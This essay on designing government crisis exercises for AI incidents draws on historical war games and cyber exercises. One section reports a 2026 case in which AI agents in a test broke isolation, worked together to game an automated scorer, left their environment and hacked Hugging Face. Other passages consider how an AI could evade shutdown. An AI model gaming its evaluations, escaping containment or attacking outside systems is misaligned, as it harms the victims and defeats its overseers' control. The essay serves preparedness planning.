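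A human red team can make that choice, but it will tend to do so for human reasons, and the blue team will look for human reasons too. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games about a crisis between nuclear powers, run in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that took part in the Los Alamos game. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. One group received an estimate of how far the rival state had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services, while the other had to guess. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, although a comparison this small can detect only a large difference. In discussion, the players generally treated the crisis as a contest between human leaders and looked for diplomats who could carry a clear message to the other side.

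That was sensible because the rival was a state. But ministers facing an AI system may have no leader to telephone, and planners will have to counter the habit of looking for one. The CSIS design was also limited because the organisers had fixed the rival's moves in advance. This made the groups easy to compare, but the rival escalated in every round whatever the players did.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

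Organisers can find it hard to tolerate an opponent who acts freely, even when the enemy is human. Congress ordered the US armed forces to hold Millennium Challenge, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 personnel. The exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept of fast, well-informed war. Some units moved in the field, and 42 linked computer simulations simulated the rest. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general in a Gulf state threatened the region and his forces held disputed islands.

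Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue opponent in Millennium Challenge 2002. He later called the $250 million event "rigged". According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains government records, one of its staff requested his report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies. The report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives his complaints in detail, with his assessment of how much each restriction damaged the experiment.

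The organisers carefully controlled what red could know. Technicians removed Van Riper's links to blue's data, and he followed events through a mock news channel and filtered pictures of his own units. He hid his plans even from the ambassador who was playing the head of his government, and learned after the exercise that the ambassador had also hidden things from him.

Van Riper had red attack first because blue's diplomacy convinced him that war was coming anyway. Blue sent red's government a written demand, and then a declaration with eight conditions and a deadline of 27 July. He tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July he flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of American landing ships came through the straits, and he decided to strike before the Americans could. Missiles and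 aircraft hit the fleet together, with some attacks coming from commercial ships. The simulated battle group lost in ten minutes. Blue's analysts had noted on 15 July that red seemed to be training for simultaneous strikes on an important American ship.

After the attack, a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare judged that red had destroyed or disabled major warships and amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. The control team ruled that blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Staff later found that the software had prevented blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer threw out every hit by an air-launched missile, and his total fell by one cruiser. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had set the losses by working backwards from the smallest fleet blue needed to carry on.

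After that, red's freedom shrank quickly. The controllers changed the night-time rules twice in the first days, and at one point the rules allowed blue to start combat but not red. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, because blue had not cleared the way for its landings and live troops were due to carry them out. Red units had to turn on their air-defence radars so that blue could hit them, and controllers planned to switch off any that survived. When blue's planners could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. Blue failed to find the rogue general in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his whereabouts every day until his planned death on 9 August.

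Van Riper had also intended to use nerve gas if blue invaded. The director refused, saying it did not fit the general's "persona", although Van Riper maintained that the character he was given would have used it. The controllers turned down a second request because blue would have needed a response more secret than the exercise allowed.

General W. F. Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that he had chosen Van Riper because he was controversial, and that an experiment on new concepts differed from an exercise against an enemy. The command had its transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole event, so real troops could not wait for simulated gas to clear. He agreed that red had sunk the fleet,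 but blamed the software. Live ships had to use training lanes close to the American coast, and the software had moved the simulated ships inshore to match, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' defensive systems had also been firing at civilian traffic, so staff had shut them off. Kernan denied that anyone had settled the results in advance, and regretted having promised "free play".

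Much of this defence is sound. An organiser with 13,500 people in the field can reasonably bring a sunk fleet back into play on the fourth day, and because of the software faults, the ten-minute defeat is poor evidence of what would have happened at sea. The command also did not approve everything it had tested, since Kernan said that two of the four main concepts were not ready. He praised a system that let a commander plan from an aircraft, whose value did not depend on what the enemy did.

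But the defence does not address the exercise's purpose, which was to find out whether a new way of fighting would defeat an enemy quickly. That depends on how the enemy acts, and from 29 July the enemy was following instructions. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that new adversaries were unlikely to wait while American forces adapted to them, yet red had to wait for much of the exercise.

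### Things that would not occur to anyone

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist who helped run crisis games for officials in the 1960s, pointed out that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. Games can help because another player may think of what you missed. In a small example from Millennium Challenge, the control team's intelligence staff assumed that once blue had destroyed red's communications network, red would fall back on mobile phones and satellite links, which blue could intercept. Van Riper instead used couriers, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. The staff corrected their assumption only after detailed briefings on how he worked.

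When a person plays an AI system more capable than they are, they can use only the strategies they can think of themselves. A club chess player can't play like a grandmaster by asking himself what a grandmaster would do, because he doesn't know enough to answer. If a human red team beats the government in such an exercise, a more capable opponent could probably have done so too, but if the government wins, it has learned only that it can beat those particular people.

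Schelling's point is less of an obstacle to foreseeing moves that anybody can imagine but that scenarios leave out because no human enemy would have the motive or the stamina for them. A planner can picture hundreds of hackers who work around the clock without pay, some of them spoiling their own chances in order to help the others. Few would have put that into a scenario before the summer of 2026, because no such people exist.

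### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents here are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total on site at OpenAI and took no payment from the company, but it had the right to remove non-public information from their text.

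OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 later took part in the attack.

The agents were taking a test of cyber skills, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They began working together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack grew out of that work. METR and Redwood's Greenblatt think the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers mattered less. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully show their motives.

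The victim, the developer and the public learned about the attack at different times. Most of the dates come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai published on 24 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8 July | Agents in the test begin exchanging messages |
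| About 9 July | First attempt to leave the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and blames an autonomous AI agent system |
| About 20 July | The two companies speak about it for the first time |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its technology was responsible |
| 26 August | The outside investigators publish their findings |

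According to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI realised that the attacking AI system was its own only after Hugging Face's announcement, about a week after the attack began. Early accounts also described a single agent. A government asked to respond on 16 July would have known that the intruder was an AI system, but not whose it was, how many agents were involved or what they were trying to do.

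The incident fills in parts of the table that planners previously had to guess. The opponent observed and adapted, as a human hacker would. The agents did not need to copy themselves to become numerous, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them for the test. Their motive was a passing score, which few investigators of a break-in would consider. It left little to bargain over, since only OpenAI could give that score. One of the three investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised them. A control team of civil servants can hardly expect to foresee such an attack if a specialist in AI behaviour did not.

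### Whether a cyber exercise would do

The attack also looked much like an ordinary intrusion, so planners could reasonably conclude that they need no new kind of exercise. According to Satter and colleagues, Hugging Face had contained the intruders, and somebody had alerted the FBI, well before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face did not have to understand the intruders' motive to contain them. Defenders are used to going a week without knowing who attacked them, and national cyber exercises have long rehearsed detection, containment and disclosure. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the attack was probably a deviation, the lowest grade, which extends up to the level of economic damage that American agencies use to define a national-level event.

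*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) gives reasons to be careful with this argument. Analysts who study cyberattacks have decades of data on real attackers and a standard way to break an attack into steps. Those who study loss of control have neither, and no catastrophic cases are on record. These gaps matter more for estimating probabilities than for writing scenarios, which need only be plausible. But a planner who reuses a cyber template also takes over its opening, in which an alarm goes off, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of control might have no clear starting event.

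The July attack itself provides two better objections, one of which concerns how it ended. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to many of the agents, including all the main coordinators they identified, having reached the end of their runs, and partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer. A company that rehearses only its own containment could credit that containment with ending an attack that was already subsiding for other reasons. A more persistent system would have been a harder test.

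An AI exercise also differs from a cyber exercise in who should have a seat. In a cyber exercise, whoever sent the attacker is an enemy. The agents in July belonged to a company that had every reason to stop them, and presumably would have done so had it known what they were doing. Identifying the attacker was therefore a way to end the attack, as well as useful to prosecutors. A template with no player for the developer leaves out this way of ending an attack. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents on AI developers' safety arrangements mention a power to pause or restrict a system without naming who holds it. Each company may have such a person, but a minister in an exercise could usefully ask for a name and a telephone number.

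An existing cyber exercise template would work well enough for a company in Hugging Face's position, but a government that used one unchanged would probably rehearse only the easier part of the problem.

### Building a better red team

Exercises should recruit expert red players who have spent months reading what AI agents do when a task goes wrong. They would at least avoid giving the system a human grudge. Van Riper's experience suggests that letting an expert play freely is harder than finding one. Joint Forces Command deliberately chose him as a difficult opponent, then overruled him when his moves caused difficulties. Before play begins, the control team and the red commander should agree in writing which moves the controllers may veto and for what reasons. When the opponent is an AI system, "out of character" should not be an accepted reason, because nobody can say which behavior would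 be in character.

Several independent red teams would produce more ideas than one, as the differing runs of the Los Alamos scenario suggest. Millennium Challenge had a second, specialist red team besides Van Riper's. If the teams work separately from the same start pack, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much they have all missed. Suppose one team thinks of 20 ways to get round a shutdown and another thinks of 15, with 5 on both lists. The formula ecologists use to estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish gives a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. The two teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The estimate will usually be too low, because people with similar training think of similar things. It also leaves out whatever no human would think of, so it doesn't solve Schelling's problem.

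AI models can play the opponent themselves, and they are the only nonhuman players available. They are fast, so a control team can run the same crisis a hundred times. But a model told to act as a rogue AI may well draw on what people have written about rogue AIs, and its moves would then still reflect human imagination. It may also hold back because its developer trained it to avoid harm. The agents in July were not playing a part, so their behaviour is better evidence than any performance. They also broke out of a test that OpenAI thought it had sealed, so a model in an exercise should have no network access and should only submit written moves to an umpire. The model would probably be most useful for suggesting ideas to a human red team.

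The control team can also rule that a move succeeded without explaining how. It might tell players that the system is running again in two data centres they disconnected that morning, and that nobody knows how. Because nobody has to think of the method, a human team can represent an opponent cleverer than itself. The players then have to decide what to do when a measure they relied on has failed and they can't find out why.

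The drawback is that the control team can justify anything this way. It would be using the same power that controllers used to refloat the fleet in 2002, this time in red's favour, and players who suspect a trick will stop taking the crisis seriously. The controllers can limit the damage by writing down beforehand how many unexplained moves they will allow and what each may achieve, then rolling dice to see whether each move works. The after-action report should list these moves separately. If ministers took four hours to accept that disconnection had failed, that is a valid finding about the ministers, even though the control team invented the failure. But the system's return to the data centres is not evidence that a real system could manage it.

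## Cyber exercises as a model for fast-moving incidents

In Eligible Receiver 97, five years before Millennium Challenge, the Pentagon let a red team attack its working computer networks without warning the people who defended them. The exercise exposed weaknesses that real intruders exposed again eight months later. Planners of an AI exercise have good reason to study it and its successors, because a cyber crisis can unfold before a committee can meet, and much of it happens on machines that private companies own.

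### Eligible Receiver 97

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the US military exercise of the same name from declassified documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held the exercise from 9 to 13 June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to force a change in US policy. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend how to respond.

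The first wave of attacks, on power supplies and emergency phone lines in several cities, took place only on paper, although the planners based it on weaknesses in real systems. In the second wave, the red team broke into actual computer systems. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a later Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, lists the team's priority targets, including the National Military Command Center and the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations commands. Using hacking tools that anyone could obtain, the team altered and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted phone service. Meanwhile, actors playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea.

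Richard Marshall, then a senior NSA lawyer, recalled in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that before the exercise he had to persuade the attorney general that it would neither break the law nor bring down the internet. *Four Days in June* also reports that the red team gained full control of more than 35 government networks. The article relies on conversations with participants twenty years later, and the Joint Chiefs' briefing does not include that figure.

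Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the red team had the blue team "on the run" by the third day and used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. Minihan (1998), then the NSA's director, told the Senate in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* that the exercise showed that fewer than thirty people with a nominal budget could do considerable damage to poorly defended systems. But the Pentagon already knew that its networks were easy to enter. At the same hearing, transcribed in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cyber Attack* (1998), the CIA's director said that a defence agency had made 38,000 test attacks on the Pentagon's systems in 1995. It succeeded in 65 per cent of them, and 63 per cent went undetected.

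The exercise showed, as those tests could not, that nobody had authority over the response. The Joint Staff took charge by default, which it could not legally have done in a real conflict. No military command's mission covered an attack on the networks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999). A Marine general who observed the exercise reported that players struggled to tell a crime from a military attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the armed forces should act. The Joint Chiefs concluded that national decision-making was too slow for attacks of this kind.

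### Solar Sunrise and the task force

The Pentagon followed up quickly at first. According to *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides from that summer, the NSA had passed 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supported the department's networks. The Joint Staff planned to test the fixes in later exercises.

On 1 February 1998, intruders began breaking into unclassified US military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. They compromised at least 11 defence systems (National Security Archive, 2023) while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. The trail led through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Clinton that these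 might be the first shots of a cyber war, according to the Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Investigators needed more than three weeks, and sought nine court orders, before they reached two 16-year-olds in California and an Israeli teenager who had guided them. Military administrators had been told in December to patch the flaw, but many had not.

"Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise," Hamre said, using the Pentagon's name for the intrusions. The Joint Chiefs also saw the intrusions as confirming the exercise's findings. Both revealed weak detection, unsettled legal questions and an organisation that could not react quickly. The exercise was accurate about the defenders, but its planners had imagined an attack by hostile states with a political demand. The real culprits were teenagers, one of whom said they had done it "for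 the power". The exercise may have made officials quicker to suspect a hostile state, though the Gulf deployment was reason enough.

According to the U.S. Air Force planning slides *JTF Computer Network Defense*, both events had shown a lack of central control, and in August 1998 the Joint Chiefs decided to put one body in charge of defending the whole department's networks. The defence secretary signed the charter of the new Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense on 4 December. It had a staff of 24, according to Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999). It became fully operational in June 1999, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense* (2019), and after several reorganisations became part of today's Cyber Command.

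Its first commander, John Campbell, said that the unit grew out of Eligible Receiver, and Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reports his view that the real intrusions reinforced the lesson. The exercise identified what the Pentagon had to fix, but it probably took a real attack to get it fixed. Fourteen months passed between the exercise and the Joint Chiefs' decision, and there was still nobody in charge when the teenagers broke in halfway through that period.

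### Three recurring formats

The best-known recurring cyber exercises leave working networks alone. They differ in whom they train and in whether anyone keeps score.

| Exercise | Frequency | Players | What organisers measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Storm | About every two years since 2006 | Over 2,200 people in April 2024, from government and private companies | How well organisations follow their plans and share information; no score |
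| GridEx | Every second November since 2011 | Electricity companies, grid coordinators and government agencies | Gaps in response and communication; no score |
| Locked Shields | Almost every spring since 2010 | National and multinational teams, with about 4,000 people in 2025 | Points for defence, reporting, and legal and media work |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the Cyber Storm exercises, which Congress ordered, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. Planners from the participating organisations agree on a scenario and work out how it would affect each of them. During play, controllers send out injects, and players at their usual workplaces investigate, call their contractors and decide whom to tell. One company's report can change what another knows. The eighth edition, in 2022, lasted three days and involved about 200 organisations, according to CISA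 (2022). HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* calls the series full-scale, but in FEMA's terms it is closer to a functional exercise, since nobody repairs a real network.

Players in the 2024 Cyber Storm exercise faced an attack on cloud services, the computing power and storage that organisations rent from large providers. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* describes the exercise's aim of testing the "shared responsibility model", under which the provider secures the underlying machines and the customer secures its own accounts and data. This arrangement fails when each assumes the other is watching for intruders. An AI system outside human control would probably also run on rented machines, so this scenario is closer to an AI crisis than most. CISA published its after-action report in September 2024 and scheduled the tenth Cyber Storm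 for autumn 2026.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's power grid, runs the GridEx exercise. Its staff write a central scenario that combines cyber and physical attacks, and each company's planners adapt it to their own equipment. For two days, operators decide what they would do and contact neighbouring companies, the police and the industry's information-sharing centre, while the real grid runs as normal. Company executives and senior officials hold a separate tabletop on questions that operators cannot settle, such as emergency government orders. This lets technical staff and leaders work on the same crisis without sitting through each other's work.

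Locked Shields is the only one of the three with a live opponent throughout. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn builds a copy of an invented country's networks for each blue team. A red team then attacks all the copies over two days, while software checks whether services such as email and power control still work. A blue team that unplugs everything loses points for the outage, so teams must weigh security against keeping the country running. They also answer legal questions and handle the press. But the red team has to treat every blue team alike to keep the competition fair, which limits how far it can improvise. A high score also shows only that a team defended this network better than its rivals did.

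### What predicts a good performance

Scores don't explain why one team did better than another. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reasons in five tabletop exercises with 76 participants, mostly students, in 23 teams. Each team played an incident response unit for about 90 minutes and communicated with simulated outsiders by email. Teams had up to 18 tasks, such as blocking a suspicious address or reporting on a breach.

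The researchers graded each task and each team's emails on a six-step scale of mental effort, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and measured the gap between the two. The gap was large if, for example, a task required a team to judge whether to notify the national cyber agency and the team only asked a colleague for access logs. On a scale from 0 to 2, each extra point of gap cut the odds of completing the task by about a third (odds ratio 0.65, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90). A team with an 80 per cent chance of completing a task when its emails matched the task's level would have about a 72 per cent chance with a gap of one point.

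The effect is modest. The gap and the type of email together explained about 4 per cent of the variation in success, and unmeasured differences between teams explained much more. The researchers also assigned the largest gap to every task without an email, even though some easy tasks did not need one, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the software's activity logs did better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the records came from the same stretch of play as the task itself, so the model's predictions may partly reflect success that was already under way. These results don't show how ministers or experienced engineers would perform, or whether doing well in an exercise helps in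 a real incident.

Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran 25 exercises for 743 participants on the same software, described in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026). They report more engagement and better collaboration, but their evidence is questionnaires and instructors' impressions. Their most useful lesson is that designers naturally think in stories and find it hard to specify what happens if players never take the expected step. When simulating a fast incident, the control team also has to prepare consequences for inaction.

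### Why pace matters

Suppose officials need three hours to gather and agree on a response. In a pandemic in which infections double every three days, that delay raises the number of infected people by about 3 per cent. A ballistic missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so it would land long before the officials agreed. If an intruder doubles the number of machines he controls every half hour, he will control 64 times as many after three hours. That doubling time is hypothetical, and real intrusions spread at widely varying speeds.

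| | Missile attack | Cyber incident | Pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from warning to serious harm | Minutes | Hours, sometimes less | Days to weeks |
| Who has time to take part | A head of government and a few advisers | Duty staff, with ministers joining later | Ministers, scientists and parliaments |
| What to settle beforehand | Who may order a response, and from which options | Who may disconnect systems, block traffic and demand records | Legal powers, supplies and testing capacity |

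Cyber exercises have an advantage over the pandemic exercises, which ended before players' decisions could affect the scripted epidemic. When a blue team disconnects a server, it can see the effect within the hour, so a two-day exercise can run at real speed and still show players the results of their choices.

Cyberattacks usually spread much faster than defenders can understand them. In Solar Sunrise, officials took about a week to conclude that they were probably facing ordinary hackers, according to Hamre in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998). Without waiting for that answer, staff went onto 24-hour shifts and repaired vulnerable machines, and investigators steered the intruders towards computers they had already compromised and fed them worthless files. These steps would have made sense whoever the attacker was, so a government can safely delegate decisions like them in advance.

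Retaliation is different because it depends on knowing who attacked. If a commander had held standing permission to hit back in February 1998, Iraq would have been the obvious target. The planners of the 1998 task force sensibly gave it authority to direct action across the whole department to stop or contain an attack, but not to start offensive action.

Even containment can do harm if false alarms trigger it. In 1999 the Pentagon was detecting 80 to 100 suspected intrusions a day, of which about 10 needed a closer look, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. At that rate, a duty officer would examine about 3,650 cases a year. Most would turn out to be teenagers, and shutting down a major system each time would do more damage than they did. A delegated measure should therefore cause little disruption, be easy to reverse, and expire unless somebody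 senior renews it. For example, a cloud company's duty engineer might suspend an account for six hours without asking anyone, while a minister would have to approve a longer suspension or one that affected a hospital.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried a scenario of this kind at a symposium in Washington in April 2025. Players representing American agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that current crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of such events. One participant said that no plan existed. The organisers reported no timings, so their conclusion about speed is only an impression. A control team could test it by recording when a player first suspects a problem, when someone with authority learns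 of it, and when someone acts.

### How well the model fits AI

What cyber planners have learned about dealing with private owners should apply almost unchanged to an AI incident. The developer would hold the model, a cloud company would hold the machines, and the victims would hold much of the evidence. Solar Sunrise shows that evidence can move slowly even when its owners cooperate. Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had passed through, gave the FBI its system records on 13 February, twelve days after the first break-ins. On 24 February the FBI was still collecting users' consent for a full backup. An AI developer's records could be far more informative than a university's, since they may include an AI agent's messages and written reasoning. In an exercise, officials should request such records under existing law, and the control team should time the response.

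Disputed attribution also carries over to AI crises, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. Cyber exercises give players practice in describing a threat publicly while they are still unsure of its source. The human adversaries they usually face in these exercises are a less useful model. Solar Sunrise ended when the FBI served warrants on two boys, but there would be nobody to arrest for an AI system's decisions.

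Cyber responders can often expect a fix. Minihan told the Senate that the flaws behind Solar Sunrise were relatively easy to repair. Part of the response to an AI incident might be as simple, such as closing the hole through which a system left its test environment. But if the system's behaviour came from its training, the developer might have no single flaw to correct, and retraining might suppress the behaviour in tests without removing it. When players hear that engineers have closed the hole, they should have to ask whether the system would look for another.

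Backups pose a similar problem. Hamre described how an organisation recovers after an intruder has altered its data: staff reload older tapes and check whether the records look right, which is slow and expensive. This works because the older copy predates the intrusion. A hospital could restore patient records the same way after an AI system had tampered with them, but an earlier version of the AI system may have had the same tendency without anyone noticing. A control team could let players restore a service with last month's model on the second day and have the problem return on the fourth. Ministers would then have to decide how long hospitals could manage without the service, while not knowing which earlier version was safe.

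## What taking part does to senior leaders

Organisers want ministers to take part in exercises partly because they expect the experience to change them. They expect a minister who has practised deciding whether to shut down a suspect AI model that a hospital's software relies on to decide better in a real crisis. The usual evidence comes from American nuclear exercises of the early 1980s, in which a president watched a simulated war, a defence secretary took part in one, and both supposedly became more cautious. Declassified documents only partly support these accounts.

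### Ivy League

From 1 to 5 March 1982, the US government rehearsed nuclear war with the Soviet Union in an exercise called Ivy League. At the same time, an exercise called Nine Lives moved possible successors to the president to secret locations, and another, Rex 82 Alpha, tested whether the rest of the government could keep working. In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for the President* (1982), officials told Ronald Reagan that White House staff would take part from their real offices, for realism, and asked him to help find suitable stand-ins. William Rogers, Richard Nixon's former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president.

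The Pentagon still keeps the scenario secret, but a few weeks later the Wall Street Journal obtained an outline, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. In it, American forces came under attack in South Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe. The Soviets used chemical weapons and fired a nuclear weapon at an American ship, and Rogers answered the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day, a 5,000-megaton Soviet attack killed Rogers's character in the White House. Helms, aboard an airborne command post, ordered a massive retaliation. By one unsourced account, the players applauded.

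That ending is poor evidence of what real leaders would do, because the planners had written it in advance. In May 1981 the Joint Staff was already drafting a memo for the secretary of state that described a nuclear strike on North America and a simulated American reply. The exercise tested procedures, and the Joint Chiefs called it "no fault", meaning nobody would second-guess the players' basic decisions.

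Reagan saw only a little of the exercise. He visited the players in the White House Situation Room on 1 March. Thomas Reed, a national security aide, later wrote that the president saw a preview of the Soviet attack in which much of the country "turned into a sea of red". Reagan's diary for that day mentions only his work on some speeches. On 5 March he telephoned the players from his ranch and prayed that the country would "never have to use the procedures we have tested".

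Reagan probably learned more from the preparations for Ivy League than from the exercise itself. On 4 February Reed warned colleagues that Reagan had not yet had a full briefing on the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war, and would understand the exercise better if he had one. The briefing took place on 26 February, thirteen months after Reagan took office. Nixon had received his within days of taking office. The outline for Reagan's briefing put American deaths in a massive attack at 80 million without civil defence, and warning of an attack by land-based missiles at about 25 minutes. Prompting this overdue briefing was a modest benefit of Ivy League, but it's the best documented one.

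The briefing outline also listed choices that Reagan did not really have. One was to spare particular cities, but Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, said the target planners had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare the cities would have destroyed them anyway. Another was to launch missiles while a Soviet attack was on its way. The planners regarded that as a purely military matter, and Reagan did not get a real option to do it until later in the decade. An exercise could have exposed the problem with sparing cities if Rogers had ordered a strike that spared Moscow and an umpire had used the real target list to work out what would be left of the city. Nobody had a reason to try this because the exercise was about procedures.

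In his 2004 memoir, Reed, who had arranged the briefings, wrote that Reagan absorbed them well and asked questions that showed him trying to grasp the consequences of a nuclear exchange. But the National Security Archive judges that nobody knows what Reagan thought of either the briefing or the exercise.

Reagan's decisions in 1982 do not show a change of heart. On 20 May, eleven weeks after Ivy League, he signed a directive that called for the ability to sustain "protracted nuclear conflict", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. In September he approved plans to disperse and hide future presidents in wartime, an idea rehearsed in Nine Lives. A president can hate nuclear weapons and still sign such papers to deter an enemy, but the only policy that clearly matches the exercises, the dispersal plan, is about surviving a nuclear war.

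### Proud Prophet

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had also endorsed the idea of a long nuclear war in guidance he signed in March 1982. In June 1983 he and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were leading players in a Pentagon war game called Proud Prophet. In *The Second Nuclear Age*, Yale professor Paul Bracken writes that the two men followed the policies officials had prepared for a real crisis. The simulated conflict grew from limited strikes into general nuclear war. Half a billion people died in the first exchanges, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and starvation.

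According to TableTap's *Proud Prophet*, an unsigned web page, Weinberger took part in secret and was the first defence secretary to play a war game. The secrecy is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from a sitting defence secretary's choices. Whether he was the first depends on what counts as a war game, because his predecessor, Harold Brown, had taken part in a nuclear exercise in 1977.

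Bracken credits Proud Prophet with ending talk of limited nuclear use in the Reagan administration. The public record isn't enough to confirm this, because the Pentagon has released the game's report only with massive deletions, and historians do not know whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on it. The source of the game's death toll is also unclear. TableTap attributes a passage containing the figure to the official report, while the National Security Archive quotes nearly the same words from Bracken.

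The record on limited strikes points the other way. Miller said that the small attack options presidents had been requesting since Nixon did not really exist in the early 1980s, because the Soviet leadership could not have told a "limited" American strike from a major one. Usable limited options arrived only in the late 1980s, after Weinberger had insisted on them. So planning for limited use continued after the game, and the defence secretary who had played in it was asking for smaller strikes. Perhaps Proud Prophet taught him that the existing options were too big. Officials may also have stopped talking about limited war in public while they improved the plans for it. Either would fit a weaker form of Bracken's claim, that the game made the administration more careful about what it said.

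Miller's remark also suggests that the game might have escalated because the Soviet team saw the strikes as they would have looked from Moscow and so had little reason to treat them as limited.

A New York Times article on the game reported that the war escalated much faster than the players, including Weinberger, had expected. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about that article, argues that this should surprise nobody, since nuclear weapons leave no room for subtle strategy. Yet it surprised Weinberger, who had been defence secretary for more than two years. His surprise is a better argument for including him in the game than anything the record shows about later policy.

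### Able Archer 83

An exercise can also affect leaders who do not take part. NATO held Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet. The allies ran dozens of exercises a year, but according to The Week this was the first in which they practised new procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear weapons. The exercise ended on the last morning with simulated nuclear strikes.

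Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since early in Reagan's presidency, in an effort called Operation RYAN. According to the Nuclear Museum, two American weapons programmes added to Soviet fears. Soviet officials thought the planned missile defence known as Star Wars might let the United States attack without fear of retaliation, and NATO was about to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany.

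The organisers seem to have seen some of the danger. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that NATO's supreme commander decided before the exercise to scale down its nuclear exchange. Afterwards, the US Strategic Air Command worried about "slips of the tongue" in which staff had called B-52 flights "strikes". Soviet eavesdroppers could have heard them.

American officials disagreed about how Moscow had read all this. A 1984 CIA review played down the danger, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that American actions "may have inadvertently" put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) published the board's report after seeking its declassification for twelve years, and regards it as proof that the war scare was real. Some critics have dismissed the literature on the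 scare as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

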